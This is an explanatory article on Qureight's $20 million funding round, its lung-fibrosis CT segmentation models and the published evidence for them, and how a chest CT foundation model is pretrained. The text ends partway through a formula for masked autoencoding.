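# Qureight's $20 million funding round and its AI foundation model of the chest

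## What Qureight announced, and how lung-fibrosis drugs are tested

Qureight is a company in Cambridge, England, that measures lung scans for drug companies running clinical trials. On 29 July 2026 it announced that it had raised $20 million in a Series B round, which is usually a start-up's second large round of venture capital. Molten Ventures, a London investment firm, led the round, joined by existing shareholders Hargreave Hale AIM VCT, XTX Ventures, Guinness Ventures, Meltwind and Ascension.

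In the release announcing the round, Qureight (2026) said it was building an "AI imaging laboratory" to house a foundation model of the chest. A foundation model is one that engineers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. This one will work on 3D chest scans, and the company expects it to reduce the data and time needed for each new disease model. According to The Next Web's *This Cambridge startup is building a ‘foundation model’ for the chest*, Qureight predicts that it will be able to make a disease model in one or two months, compared with about a year when starting from scratch. When Qureight (2026) announced a second office, in London, on 19 August, the foundation model was still in development and the company was recruiting people to work on it. Some of the new money will also pay for a larger commercial team.

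The company plans models for four new disease areas: asthma, pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs), bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways that clear mucus badly), and drug-induced lung toxicity (lung damage caused by a medicine). *Accelerating the future of lung disease trials*, by two Molten investors, Deakin and Sabanci Dinçer, lists the same four. The Next Web lists lung cancer instead of drug toxicity, possibly because of older plans. BeBeez (2024) named lung cancer as a target of the company's previous funding round. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Venturing forth* (2022), co-founder Alessandro Ruggiero described one target as "adverse drug effects in complex lung cancer patients" and also mentioned pulmonary hypertension, so the company has been interested in at least two of the four areas for years. Qureight's platform already manages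 scans in bronchiectasis and pulmonary hypertension, according to Deakin and Sabanci Dinçer, but managing a trial's scans does not require a model of the disease. The new funding is meant to produce those models.

The Next Web traces the company to a CT scan that Muhunthan Thillai, its chief executive and a practising chest physician, could not confidently read. In the longer version he gave the business school, another hospital had asked him for a second opinion on a patient with a complicated lung disease. He took the case to Ruggiero, a radiologist he hardly knew at his own hospital, Royal Papworth. They looked at the available data together and saw that the patient was deteriorating. Thillai advised a change of drugs, and the patient improved. A few weeks later the two met in a Cambridge pub, and they soon decided to start what Thillai calls a "tech company run by doctors". He explained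 its purpose in Cambridge Angels' *5 questions... An interview with Qureight's CEO, Muhunthan Thillai* (2023), saying that too many promising lung and heart drugs were failing during clinical trials.

Accounts of Qureight's founding differ. Vestbee's *Qureight raises $20M to scale AI-powered imaging platform for faster clinical trials* (2026) gives the year as 2019 and the founders as Thillai and Sam Koshy. UKTN's *Qureight founder* (2024) gives 2018, with Thillai and Ruggiero. Company records confirm the earlier year. Endole's *Qureight Limited*, a copy of the register data, shows incorporation on 4 January 2018. Companies House, the official UK register, lists three people who each held more than a quarter of the votes from that day: Thillai, Ruggiero and Piero Ricchiuto, whose entry ended that March. Koshy is not on the list, but it would not include a founder with a smaller stake. The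 later date may come from Thillai, who said in April 2022, more than four years after incorporation, that it had all started "three years ago".

### The disease and the scan

Qureight's current models measure lung fibrosis, the scarring of lung tissue. The form most studied in drug trials is idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), where "idiopathic" means the cause is unknown. Scar tissue builds up around the tiny air sacs where oxygen passes into the blood. The lungs stiffen and hold less air, less oxygen gets through, and the patient becomes breathless, first during exertion and later at rest.

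Without treatment, half of patients die within two to four years of diagnosis, according to *Use of supplemental oxygen therapy in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, a study of 16,003 people. *Epidemiology of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, which used a population registry, found a mean survival of 3.5 years, though registry figures can differ somewhat from those of hospital clinics. Pinching (2026), in *Jascayd gains UK licence for treatment of pulmonary fibrosis*, cites a five-year survival rate of 45.6%. These figures depend on how ill patients were at diagnosis and whether they received the newer drugs.

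The disease mainly affects men over 60. *Evaluation of Factors Affecting Mortality in Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes some patients who stay stable for long periods and others who deteriorate rapidly and die. Doctors have no measurement that reliably predicts which course a patient will take. This is a serious problem when testing drugs. A group given a useless drug may do well just because it includes more of the stable patients, so trials need enough people for such differences to even out.

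The drugs pirfenidone and nintedanib, on the market since the first half of the 2010s, slow the loss of lung function but don't stop it. In July 2026 the UK regulator approved nerandomilast, which Pinching calls the first new IPF treatment in over a decade. *FDA Accepts Inhaled Treprostinil sNDA for IPF* (McCrear, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects to finish reviewing another drug for IPF, inhaled treprostinil, in late April 2027.

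Doctors see the scarring on a CT scan. The scanner takes X-rays from many angles, and a computer turns them into a 3D image made of thin slices. For lung fibrosis, doctors use high-resolution CT (HRCT), which has especially thin slices. *Identification of risk factors for acute exacerbation of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* describes a typical procedure, in which the patient lies face up and breathes in fully while the machine images the whole lung in slices less than a millimetre thick. A radiologist trained the patients in the breathing beforehand. Breathing in fully matters because a half-filled lung looks denser than a full one, and the extra density can be mistaken for disease.

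Healthy lung looks dark on the image because it is mostly air. Fibrosis appears as a net of fine pale lines, called reticulation, and in advanced areas as clusters of small holes with thick walls, called honeycombing. Hazy grey patches, called ground-glass opacity, can have several causes. When reticulation and honeycombing are concentrated at the base and outer edges of the lungs, radiologists call this a usual interstitial pneumonia (UIP) pattern, the hallmark of IPF. A patient with a clear UIP pattern may not need a surgical biopsy.

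A radiologist's description is hard to average across hundreds of patients, so trials need numbers. An imaging biomarker is a number taken from a scan that indicates the state or course of a disease. In the study just described, commercial software sorted the lung into normal tissue, reticulation, honeycombing and other patterns, then reported each as a percentage. The most important imaging biomarker in IPF is fibrosis extent, the amount of scarred lung. Repeating the measurement months later shows how much the scar has grown.

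### What a trial measures

IPF trials usually measure forced vital capacity (FVC), which comes from a breathing test rather than a scan. The patient inhales as deeply as possible, then blows hard into a tube until no more air comes out, and FVC is the volume exhaled. It falls as scar tissue stiffens the lungs. Among the 613 patients in *Tidal Volume in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, FVC at the start was 2.7 litres in those who survived the follow-up period and 2.3 litres in those who died or needed a transplant. Doctors often state FVC as a percentage of the value predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height.

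An endpoint is the measurement researchers use to judge whether a drug works in a trial. The organisers choose the main one, the primary endpoint, before they see any results. Health Tech World's *Qureight tech deployed in lung fibrosis clinical trial* (2025) calls change in FVC "the registrational endpoint for IPF", meaning the one that supports an application for approval. FVC has known weaknesses, including its dependence on the patient's effort, but a company that wants to sell an IPF drug normally has to show an effect on it.

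A recent trial shows how much depends on FVC. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports the headline results of a Phase 3 trial of admilparant, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill, in about 1,255 adults. The primary endpoint was the change in FVC over 52 weeks. Patients on 60 mg twice a day did significantly better than patients on placebo, a dummy treatment. The 120 mg dose also slowed the decline, but the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that it did not meet the trial's standard for ruling out chance. The company did not publish the size of either effect. McCrear reports an advantage for treprostinil of 111.8 millilitres over 52 weeks, less than a twentieth of a typical patient's FVC.

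Before a drug gets this far, it goes through earlier phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in patients, and often which dose to use. Phase 3 tests whether it does work and is safe in a much larger group. According to UNC's summary, Phase 2 involves up to several hundred people and lasts several months to two years, while Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 people and lasts one to four years.

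The trials of nerandomilast illustrate the difference between Phase 2 and Phase 3. The drug's Phase 2 trial, reviewed in *Phosphodiesterase 4B inhibition*, had 147 patients and lasted 12 weeks. Among those taking no other antifibrotic drug, the median FVC rose by 5.7 millilitres on nerandomilast and fell by 81.7 on placebo. The plausible range for the treated group was wide, from a loss of 39.1 millilitres to a gain of 50.5, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that lasts years. The Phase 3 trial in IPF, called FIBRONEER-IPF, enrolled 1,177 people, eight times as many, according to *Design of an open-label extension trial of nerandomilast (BI 1015550)*. The difference between the phases is not always so clear. ASPIRE, which tests the drug buloxibutid and uses Qureight's platform, is a Phase 2 trial but runs for 52 weeks, as long as many Phase 3 trials.

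### One patient's course through a trial

Suppose a 71-year-old man with IPF and an FVC of 2.5 litres wants to join a Phase 3 trial with entry rules like those of FIBRONEER-IPF, which are listed in *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. He meets the minimum age of 40, but he also needs an HRCT scan no more than 12 months old when screening begins. His FVC must be at least 45% of the predicted value, and his result on a separate test of how well gas passes from his lungs into his blood must be at least 25%. If he already takes nintedanib or pirfenidone, his dose must have been stable for at least 12 weeks.

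His hospital then has to show that the scan fits the diagnosis. Many trials have a central team judge this, so that the same standard applies to every patient. *Deupirfenidone compared with pirfenidone and placebo in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (ELEVATE-IPF)*, a Phase 2 trial, recruited at 87 sites in 14 countries and required central confirmation of a definite or probable UIP pattern. The patient has to wait while somebody removes his name from the files, sends them on, checks that the images are usable and gets an expert to read them.

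Once he enrolls, he is randomly assigned to a lower dose, a higher dose or placebo, with equal odds. If the trial is double-blind, neither he nor his doctors know which he has received. The staff measure his FVC at the start, as a baseline, and again at later visits. If it falls from 2.5 to 2.4 litres by week 52, his result on the primary endpoint is a loss of 100 millilitres. The analysts then compare the average change in his group with the averages in the other groups.

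Some trials also take a final scan. If scar filled 15% of a patient's lungs at the start and 18% at the end, the fibrosis extent has grown by three percentage points. Measuring this change requires two good scans of the same patient, which can be hard to get. In *Improved quality of life, reduced quantitative lung fibrosis*, a trial of inhaled pirfenidone, all 91 patients had a first scan, and 86 of those scans passed the quality check for computer analysis. Only 77 patients had follow-up at 24 weeks. The investigators had pairs of scans for 69 patients, about three-quarters of those who started, and 19 of the second scans came at 36 weeks because of COVID-19 restrictions.

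Qureight says it can save time at three points along this route. One is the wait before the man can join the trial. The company works as an imaging contract research organisation (CRO), which collects, checks and reads a trial's scans for the drug company. The Next Web reports that one of Qureight's tools cuts the time imaging decisions take from about two weeks to 48 hours.

Qureight sells imaging biomarkers that track separate structures in the lung, including airways and blood vessels, and says these "precision endpoints" speed up trials. The reasoning is that a more sensitive measurement could show a drug's effect in fewer patients, or after fewer months, than forced vital capacity (FVC) can.

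Qureight also offers synthetic control arms, which are comparison groups built from the records of patients outside the trial. Qureight (2025) claimed that using such data in place of placebo and control groups can "significantly reduce study costs and duration". In a trial the size of ALOFT-IPF, which has three equal groups, about 420 people take the placebo.

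## How Qureight's existing models measure a lung scan

Qureight's endpoints and comparison groups both depend on software that first turns a CT scan into a few volumes. The company's four tools for this measure the volume of the lungs (Lung8), airways (Air8), blood vessels (Vascul8) and scar tissue (Fibr8). *From pixels to prognosis* (2024), a review by de la Orden Kett Morais, Felder and Walsh, includes all four alongside competing products. Walsh is Qureight's chief scientist.

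The main published evidence for the tools is *Deep Learning–based Segmentation of Computed Tomography Scans Predicts Disease Progression and Mortality*, by Thillai, Oldham and colleagues (2024). The paper does not name the products, but *A systematic review of the role of quantitative CT in the prognostication*, by Dixon, Thould and colleagues (2025), cites it as a source for them. The authors have a commercial interest in the results. Thillai and Ruggiero founded Qureight, and several of the others work for AstraZeneca. AstraZeneca began a multi-year collaboration with Qureight in August 2023 (Digital Health, *Qureight collaborates with AstraZeneca for AI lung disease research*, 2023), seven months before the paper came out.

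### From scan to volume

A CT scan is a 3D grid of small boxes called voxels, each with a number for the density of the tissue there. Segmentation labels each voxel as part of a structure, such as an airway or a scar, or not. The structure's volume is then the number of its voxels multiplied by the volume of one voxel.

The scans in the study came from five manufacturers' machines and had slices between 0.5 and 5 millimetres thick. Each voxel is a long box on a thick-slice scan and closer to a cube on a thin-slice scan, so the same patch of scar can appear quite different in the data. For the fibrosis model, Thillai and colleagues therefore resampled every scan to a resolution of 1.4 millimetres. Resampling lays a new, regular grid over the old one and estimates the density at each new point from the old points around it. If the new voxels are cubes, each holds about 2.7 cubic millimetres,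 and 0.1 litre of scar fills about 36,000 of them. Resampling can't restore detail that a thick slice has blurred.

The next step is to create a lung mask, a copy of the grid with a 1 in every voxel inside the lungs and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the scan by the mask removes the ribs, heart and muscles, so the model cannot misclassify them as scar. In the published study, the team created the mask and measured lung volume with an existing open-source model that Qureight had not trained.

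The airway model, which traces the airways from the windpipe outwards, also uses the mask. Multiplying the model's result by the mask removes the windpipe and the large tubes next to it, leaving the branches within the lungs as far as the seventh generation (the seventh level of the branching tree).

The fibrosis and airway models are both 3D U-Nets, a kind of convolutional neural network. This kind of network slides small blocks of numbers, called filters, through the scan. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the scan densities they overlap and adds up the products. A high total means this part of the scan resembles the filter's pattern, which might be an edge or a thin line. Later layers apply more filters to these totals to detect more complicated shapes.

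The first half of the network, the encoder, alternates filtering with steps that shrink the grid. After several of these steps, each point summarises a large piece of lung. This wider view helps because a honeycomb cyst and an airway can look almost the same on one slice, as a dark hole with a pale wall, but over several slices the airway continues as a branching tube.

Shrinking the grid loses the exact position of things, however. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the grid back to full size. Skip connections copy the detailed grids from the encoder to the matching stages of the decoder, which can then combine the wider view with the precise location of an edge. The model outputs a probability for each voxel, and voxels with a probability above a cut-off count as scar or airway.

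### Training with two radiologists

Engineers trained both networks on scans with correct labels. After each attempt, an algorithm compared the network's labels with the correct ones and adjusted the filters slightly to reduce the mismatch.

The labels came from two radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of reporting IPF scans. In an interview, *Deep Learning and the Future of Pulmonary Fibrosis Research*, Thillai said that a radiologist might spend seven or eight hours outlining the airways on one scan. To save time, the two radiologists drew only the first set of labels from scratch. The team trained a model on these and ran it on new scans, and the radiologists corrected its mistakes. After every 20 to 30 corrections, the team retrained the model so that the next batch would need less correcting.

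This loop saves a lot of time, but it can preserve errors. A radiologist who starts from a plausible outline may leave a doubtful edge where it is, and the next model then trains on that edge. De la Orden Kett Morais and colleagues criticise older scan-reading tools for depending on radiologists' judgement and on features that experts already know about. The same criticism applies to the fibrosis and airway models in the 2024 paper, because they still reproduce radiologists' outlines. The researchers present deep learning as a way to avoid both problems, and it can be one when engineers train a network directly on what later happened to patients.

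The methods section describes a much older technique for finding blood vessels, the Frangi filter, published in 1998. This formula scores each voxel by how tube-like its surroundings are. *Pulmonary vascular volume is associated with DLCO and fibrotic score* explains that the calculation uses the Hessian matrix, a three-by-three table of numbers describing how brightness curves around a point. The matrix's three eigenvalues give the curvature along three perpendicular directions. Brightness barely changes along a vessel but drops steeply to either side, so a tube has one eigenvalue near zero and two large ones. A flat sheet has one large eigenvalue, and a round blob has three. Software repeats the calculation at several scales to find both thin and thick vessels.

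In their discussion, however, Thillai and colleagues list the vessel model among three that they built with 3D neural networks. The team may have combined the two methods, or changed from one to the other. AJMC's *Deep Learning Biomarkers Help Uncover ENV-101 Treatment Effects in IPF* (2025) describes the commercial Vascul8 as a deep learning model. Which method produced the published results matters because a formula based on shape alone may count a strand of scar as a vessel, since scar can also be long, thin and pale.

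### How closely the models match the radiologists

Thillai and colleagues tested the fibrosis and airway models on scans that they had kept out of the training set. They compared each model's labels with the radiologists' using the Dice score, a measure of overlap. If A is the set of voxels marked by the radiologist and B the set marked by the model, the score is

2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A∩B| is the number of voxels in both sets. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. Suppose the radiologist marks 100 voxels as scar, the model marks 110, and 90 of these are the same. The score is 2 × 90 / (100 + 110), or about 0.86.

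The airway model scored 0.93 on average and the fibrosis model 0.90. Neither score depended on scanner make, slice thickness or reconstruction method, which is useful because Qureight receives scans from hospitals all over the world. The fibrosis scores varied more from scan to scan, with a standard deviation of 0.11 against 0.05 for airways. Because no score can exceed 1, that spread means the fibrosis model did considerably worse than its average on some scans.

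In the interview, Thillai interpreted a score above 85% as meaning that the models are "more than 85% as accurate as a group of highly trained radiologists". The Dice score doesn't measure this. Comparing a model with radiologists requires knowing how well the radiologists' own segmentations overlap with each other. A model at 0.90 would be doing as well as could be expected if two experts reached only 0.88 on the same scans, but it would be clearly worse than the experts if they reached 0.97.

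A drug trial also needs accurate volumes, and the Dice score is an imperfect guide to those. A model that marked the right number of voxels but put half of them in the wrong place would get the volume right and score only 0.5. When measuring change, it also matters whether the errors are consistent. For the patient whose scar grows from 15% to 18% of the lung, a model that always overestimates by a tenth would report 16.5% and 19.8%. That is growth of 3.3 points instead of 3, which is close enough for most purposes. If the model overestimated only the first scan by a tenth, it would report growth of 1.5 points. Scanning the same people twice within a few days would show how large such random errors are.

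### What the volumes predicted

The team then applied all four measurements to 446 patients in PROFILE, a UK study that enrolled people newly diagnosed with IPF at several hospitals and followed them over time. Most joined before antifibrotic drugs were widely used, so the scans show largely untreated disease. The researchers divided the patients into two equal groups by recruitment date, looked for associations in the earlier group, and checked them in the later one. Over five years, 277 of the patients died. The team also checked its findings in 195 patients from Royal Papworth, the Cambridge hospital where Qureight's founders met. These patients came from a different population, and many were taking antifibrotic drugs.

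Lung volume on the scan closely followed FVC from the breathing test. The correlation was 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The square of this figure is 0.67, so lung volume accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in FVC. Nobody measured how deeply patients breathed in for the scan, and the scan and breathing test could be up to 180 days apart, which may have weakened the match. In a later analysis of 34 people in a drug trial, reported by AJMC, the squared figure for Lung8 was 0.83.

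The researchers calculated hazard ratios to see whether the volumes predicted death. Each ratio in the table is how many times higher the death rate is for each additional 0.1 litre. It is followed by the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no association. The last column adjusts for GAP stage, a standard severity score based on gender, age and lung function.

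| Volume | PROFILE, earlier patients | PROFILE, later patients | Cambridge | PROFILE combined, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.98 (0.96–0.99) | 0.97 (0.96–0.99) | 0.98 (0.96–0.99) | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |
| Airways | 1.90 (0.46–7.82) | 10.09 (2.06–49.35) | 1.82 (0.96–3.45) | 3.74 (1.28–10.92) |
| Vessels | 1.43 (1.20–1.69) | 1.31 (1.09–1.59) | 1.23 (1.01–1.50) | 1.37 (1.20–1.57) |
| Fibrosis | 1.22 (1.17–1.28) | 1.22 (1.15–1.30) | 1.11 (1.05–1.18) | 1.17 (1.12–1.22) |

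If two patients are at the same GAP stage, and one has 0.5 litres of scar and the other has 0.8, the second patient's hazard of death is about 1.6 times the first's. The difference is three steps of 0.1 litre, and each step multiplies the hazard by 1.17 (1.17 × 1.17 × 1.17 ≈ 1.6). The ends of the confidence interval give a range from 1.4 to 1.8.

The ratios in different rows are not directly comparable, because 0.1 litre is a small amount of lung but a large amount of blood vessel. A fairer comparison uses the standard deviation, a typical difference between patients. On that basis, fibrosis has the strongest association with death of the three. An increase of one standard deviation in fibrosis, about 0.3 litres, goes with a hazard about 60% higher. For vessels, an increase of about 0.1 litre goes with a hazard 37% higher, and for the lungs, a loss of about a litre goes with a hazard roughly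 a fifth higher.

The association was weaker in Cambridge, where 0.3 litres more scar went with 1.4 times the hazard before adjustment, compared with about 1.8 times in PROFILE. Patients in current drug trials often already take an antifibrotic, so the lower figure may be a better guide for them.

Lung, vessel and fibrosis volumes also predicted whether patients would survive two years without losing at least a tenth of their FVC. Thillai has said the technology "could accurately predict patient trajectories" 12 to 24 months ahead. That claim goes further than the paper's results, which are averages over groups. With a hazard ratio of 1.6, many patients with a lot of scarring will still outlive patients with little.

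In an editorial published with the paper, *Quantitative Computed Tomography in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, Calandriello (2024) welcomed the work as a major step forward but noted that nobody had compared the software with radiologists estimating the amount of scar by eye. In another recent study, software and visual estimates were each associated with death independently of the other, so a radiologist's estimate might have added information to Qureight's.

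Thillai and colleagues also found that fibrosis volume did not correlate strongly with FVC, and suggested that it might capture an aspect of the disease that breathing tests miss. The later trial data reported by AJMC make this less certain, because fibrosis accounted for about half of the variation in FVC in those 34 patients. But the paper measured fibrosis in litres, while the later analysis used a normalised figure, which usually means a share of lung volume. Lung volume is closely tied to FVC, so dividing by it may have produced some of the correlation.

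### Airways and repeat scans

The airway results are the weakest of the four. Thillai and colleagues write that higher airway volume was associated with worse survival in both halves of PROFILE. But the interval for the earlier half runs from 0.46 to 7.82, which is compatible with no association, and the Cambridge interval also includes 1. Airway volume did not predict progression over two years. The adjusted hazard ratio for death is uncertain because it is 5.41 in the paper's text and 3.74 in a table.

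These ratios look larger than they otherwise would because they are given per 0.1 litre of airway volume, which is five times the average in PROFILE (0.02 litres). For a more realistic difference of 0.01 litres, the adjusted ratio of 3.74 becomes about 1.14, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.27, which would be a modest association.

It is harder to explain why the average airway volume in Cambridge was 0.07 litres, more than three times the PROFILE figure. Both groups of patients had the same disease and almost equal average lung volumes, at about 4 litres, so a real difference of that size in their airways is unlikely. One group's measurements may have included larger airways, or its scans may have shown more of the small branches. Whatever the cause, a cut-off in litres chosen from one set of scans would not work on the other.

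Airways may still be worth measuring. EMJ's *AI Model Improves Survival Prediction in Patients with Fibrotic Lung Disease* reports on SABRE, a different model that measures airways branch by branch. In a study that included 1,284 people with fibrotic lung disease, its measurements predicted death and progression even after the researchers allowed for the extent of fibrosis. An abstract on total airway volume, also published by EMJ, reported a similar result for death. These results support the idea behind Air8, though they don't test Air8 itself.

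The part of the 2024 paper most relevant to drug trials covers only the 134 PROFILE patients who had a second scan 6 to 24 months after the first. Their lung volume fell by an average of 8.9% a year and their fibrosis volume rose by 13.2%, with a wide interval of 3.6% to 22.9%. Patients whose fibrosis increased had 2.23 times the hazard of death of those whose fibrosis was stable or shrinking, and patients whose lungs shrank had 3.41 times the hazard. The intervals for these ratios are also wide, at 1.22 to 4.08 for fibrosis and 1.36 to 8.54 for lung volume.

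These patients had their scans as part of ordinary care, and doctors may be more likely to order another scan for someone who is getting worse. Uncontrolled breathing is also a bigger problem when comparing two scans than when measuring one. If a patient breathes in less deeply the second time, perhaps because of a cough, the software will report a loss of lung volume that was not caused by new scarring.

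Vessel volume did not change significantly between scans, and the researchers could not estimate the change in airway volume because the data violated their statistical model's assumptions. They still listed airway changes among those that can identify progressive disease. Larger studies with other software support the finding on fibrosis. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Small changes in lung CT scans linked to declining lung function* describes 407 patients scanned twice, about a year apart. Small increases in scarring were strongly linked to later decline and death. In *Deep learning–based quantification of CT changes after 1 year of pirfenidone treatment*, each 5% rise in fibrosis extent was associated with a 26% higher hazard of losing at least a tenth of FVC.

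Some other inconsistencies in the 2024 paper are probably harmless. Thillai and colleagues give the number of PROFILE patients as 446 in some places and 426 or 427 in others. Leaving out the 19 patients who had no result for the gas-transfer test used in the GAP score gives 427. The paper also reports two success rates for segmentation: 99.3% for about 7,800 separate segmentations, four per scan, and 97.8% for whole scans. Both could be correct, because a scan would count as failed if one of its four segmentations failed.

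### Whether vessel volume adds anything

Thillai and colleagues adjusted each measurement for GAP stage, but they did not adjust the hazard ratio for vessels for lung volume or fibrosis. Vessel volume could therefore predict death only because it reflects one of those two.

*Absolute and lung volume-normalized deep learning-derived pulmonary vascular measures* (Rea, Sanduzzi Zamparelli and colleagues, 2026) examined this question in 118 newly diagnosed IPF patients from Naples and Paris. The researchers used a Korean company's software, which finds vessels with a 3D U-Net and refines the result with a Hessian-based filter. Over a median follow-up of 7.8 years, 72 patients died. After adjustment for clinical factors and fibrosis, patients with more vessel volume were less likely to die, the opposite of the result in PROFILE. Most of this association disappeared when the researchers also adjusted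 for lung volume. Larger lungs contain more vessels, and patients with more lung left tend to survive longer.

Vessel volume correlated more strongly with the extent of fibrosis when the researchers expressed it as a percentage of lung volume (0.65) than when they measured it in cubic centimetres (0.21). The percentage can rise without any new vessels. If scarring shrinks a 4-litre lung to 3.5 litres and its 0.25 litres of vessels stay the same, the vessel share rises from 6.3% to 7.1%. A higher percentage predicted death when the researchers considered it alone, but not after they allowed for fibrosis and the clinical factors.

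Scar tissue mislabelled as vessels might explain why the two studies found opposite results. Patients with more scarring would then appear to have more vessel volume and would also have a worse outlook, as in PROFILE. Calandriello, however, suggested that Qureight's method may exclude scar better than an older one, because its vessel volumes stayed stable over time while fibrosis grew. That is harder to accept if the team relied on the Frangi filter alone. Differences between the patients could also explain the opposite results. Rea and colleagues excluded 161 of 279 candidates, many because of scan quality or missing data, and had no record of patients' height, which affects the size of both lungs and vessels.

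Their study did not test Vascul8, and 118 patients is a small sample. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that vessel volume adds much to predicting survival in IPF once doctors know the size of the lungs and the amount of scar. The link between lung volume and survival was more consistent. In Naples and Paris, each additional 0.1 litre was associated with a hazard ratio of 0.95 before adjustment, the same direction as in PROFILE and Cambridge, despite different software and patients. Vessel measurements may be more useful in diseases of the vessels themselves, where Qureight (2025) has also tested Vascul8.

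### Older ways of measuring the same scans

Software for measuring lung scarring existed long before Qureight. Dixon and colleagues reviewed 185 studies and found that the most common tool was CALIPER, from the Mayo Clinic in the United States. CALIPER compares the mix of light and dark voxels in each small region with examples labelled by expert radiologists, then classifies the region as normal, emphysema, ground-glass, reticulation or honeycombing. It also measures "vessel-related structures", the quantity Calandriello was referring to, which includes some adjoining scar. De la Orden Kett Morais and colleagues reported that this quantity, as a share of lung volume, was the strongest predictor of death among all the CALIPER and visual scores.

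Quantitative lung fibrosis (QLF) scores the extent of scarring using a support vector machine, an earlier form of machine learning that finds the best dividing line between labelled examples. Here the examples are patches of scarred and unscarred lung. QLF has a longer record in drug trials than Qureight's tools. Thillai and colleagues count seven IPF trials that used it or a related score. QLF's value for predicting outcomes is less clear. In a registry study by Swaminathan, Weber and colleagues (2025), *Extent of lung fibrosis is of greater*, the score added no prognostic information beyond clinical variables.

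Functional respiratory imaging, from the Belgian company Fluidda, needs one scan with the lungs full and another after breathing out. To deal with uncontrolled breaths, patients breathe through a handheld device that measures the air. Software then builds 3D models of the airways and simulates how air flows through them. The method has its own trouble with blood vessels. *Longitudinal assessment of bleomycin-induced lung fibrosis by Micro-CT correlates with histological evaluation*, a study in mice, reports that without an injected dye the technique could not distinguish vessels from scar, so its fibrosis figure often included both.

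Qureight's clearest practical advantage is that its models accept ordinary hospital scans. Thillai and colleagues point out that CALIPER needs slices thinner than a millimetre and that functional respiratory imaging needs a special breathing procedure. They also report a higher success rate than other groups have published, but those groups worked with different scans. Thillai said in the interview that 3D models had proved more accurate than 2D ones on the same scans, but did not name the studies. De la Orden Kett Morais and colleagues write that direct comparisons between tools are rare, partly because the companies compete and protect their intellectual property. Dixon and colleagues could not pool the results of the 185 studies they reviewed because reporting methods varied too much, and only 19 of the studies had collected data prospectively.

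## How a foundation model of the chest is trained

Thillai estimates that outlining the airways on one scan from scratch takes a radiologist seven or eight hours, so labelling 300 scans would take more than 2,000 hours, longer than a working year. Correcting a model's drafts is quicker, but a company that builds one model per disease has to start labelling again for each one, because outlines of scar, for example, are little help in finding the thickened airway walls of asthma. Anjali Crawshaw, a chest physician, said in University Hospitals Birmingham's *Birmingham leads the way in ground-breaking work* (2023) that a shortage of specialist radiologists makes analysing complex lung scans slow and difficult.

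Pretraining avoids most of this cost. Engineers first train a network on a large collection of scans without expert labels, using an exercise whose answers are already in the data, such as filling in a hidden part of a scan (self-supervised learning). They then fine-tune the network by training it further on a smaller labelled set for one task. Pretraining can teach the network what chests usually look like on CT, so it has less to learn from the labelled scans. It can't teach the network which voxels a radiologist would call scar, so radiologists still have to label scans for fine-tuning, and more for testing the result.

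### Cutting a scan into blocks

Scans from different hospitals vary in size and resolution, so engineers standardise them first. Claessens (2026) describes a procedure that starts with densities in Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. The software cuts off values at −1,000 and +1,000, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and resamples the scan to voxels of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 millimetre. The resulting scan can have up to 512 × 512 × 384 voxels, or about 100 million numbers. That is too many to process at once, so each training example is a random crop of 256 × 256 × 128 voxels, a twelfth of the full volume.

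Many foundation models are transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots. A transformer for images divides the image into blocks and calculates how relevant each block is to every other, an operation called attention. Attention can relate the top of one lung to the base of the other in one layer, whereas a U-Net needs several.

*BertsWin* (2025) gives the numbers for a common design. The scan is a cube with 224 voxels along each side, about 11.2 million in total. It is divided into 2,744 blocks of 16 × 16 × 16 voxels, with 14 blocks along each side. At the 1.4-millimetre resolution of Qureight's published fibrosis model, the cube would be about 31 centimetres across, roughly enough for an adult's lungs, and each block would be 2.2 centimetres across.

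The network then turns the densities in each block into a list of numbers called an embedding:

e = xW + b

Here x is the block's densities written out in a row, W is a table of weights, and b is a list of offsets. Training adjusts W and b. *Structured Proxy Features for Multimodal NSCLC Survival Prediction from Pretreatment CT* (2026) applies the method to lung tumours, using blocks of only 4 × 4 × 4 voxels. The formula turns each block's 64 densities into 768 numbers. The software also adds a code for the block's position, since the densities alone don't show which part of the chest they came from.

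Comparing all these blocks with one another takes a lot of memory. *PaCX-MAE* (2026) divides a chest X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels into only 196 blocks. The CT scan has 14 times as many blocks but 196 times as many pairs to compare, about 7.5 million. If a network has 12 layers, makes 12 separate sets of comparisons in each, and stores every result in two bytes, the comparisons alone take up about 2.2 gigabytes per scan. Halving the width of the blocks to capture finer detail would produce 21,952 blocks, and the comparisons would need about 139 gigabytes. Newer software can avoid storing all the results at once, but it still has to calculate them.

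Memory therefore limits the design of these models. VoxelFM, the model in *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026), was the largest its developers could fit on processors with 48 gigabytes of memory. The paper also describes how other models save memory. M3D takes in only 32 slices per scan, so if the scan covers 30 centimetres of chest, each slice represents more than 9 millimetres, which is thicker than any slice in Qureight's 2024 study. Slices this thick would lose detail needed to measure thin airway walls. RadFM uses wide blocks of 4 × 32 × 32 voxels. CT-CLIP processes slices separately in its early layers and links them later.

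### Rebuilding hidden blocks

In masked autoencoding, the software hides most of the blocks at random and trains the network to rebuild them. If it hides 75% of the 2,744 blocks, 686 remain. The encoder, the main part of the network, processes only these. A smaller decoder adds placeholders for the 2,058 missing blocks and predicts their densities. The software compares the predictions with the real scan, and training adjusts both parts to reduce this loss:

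L = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

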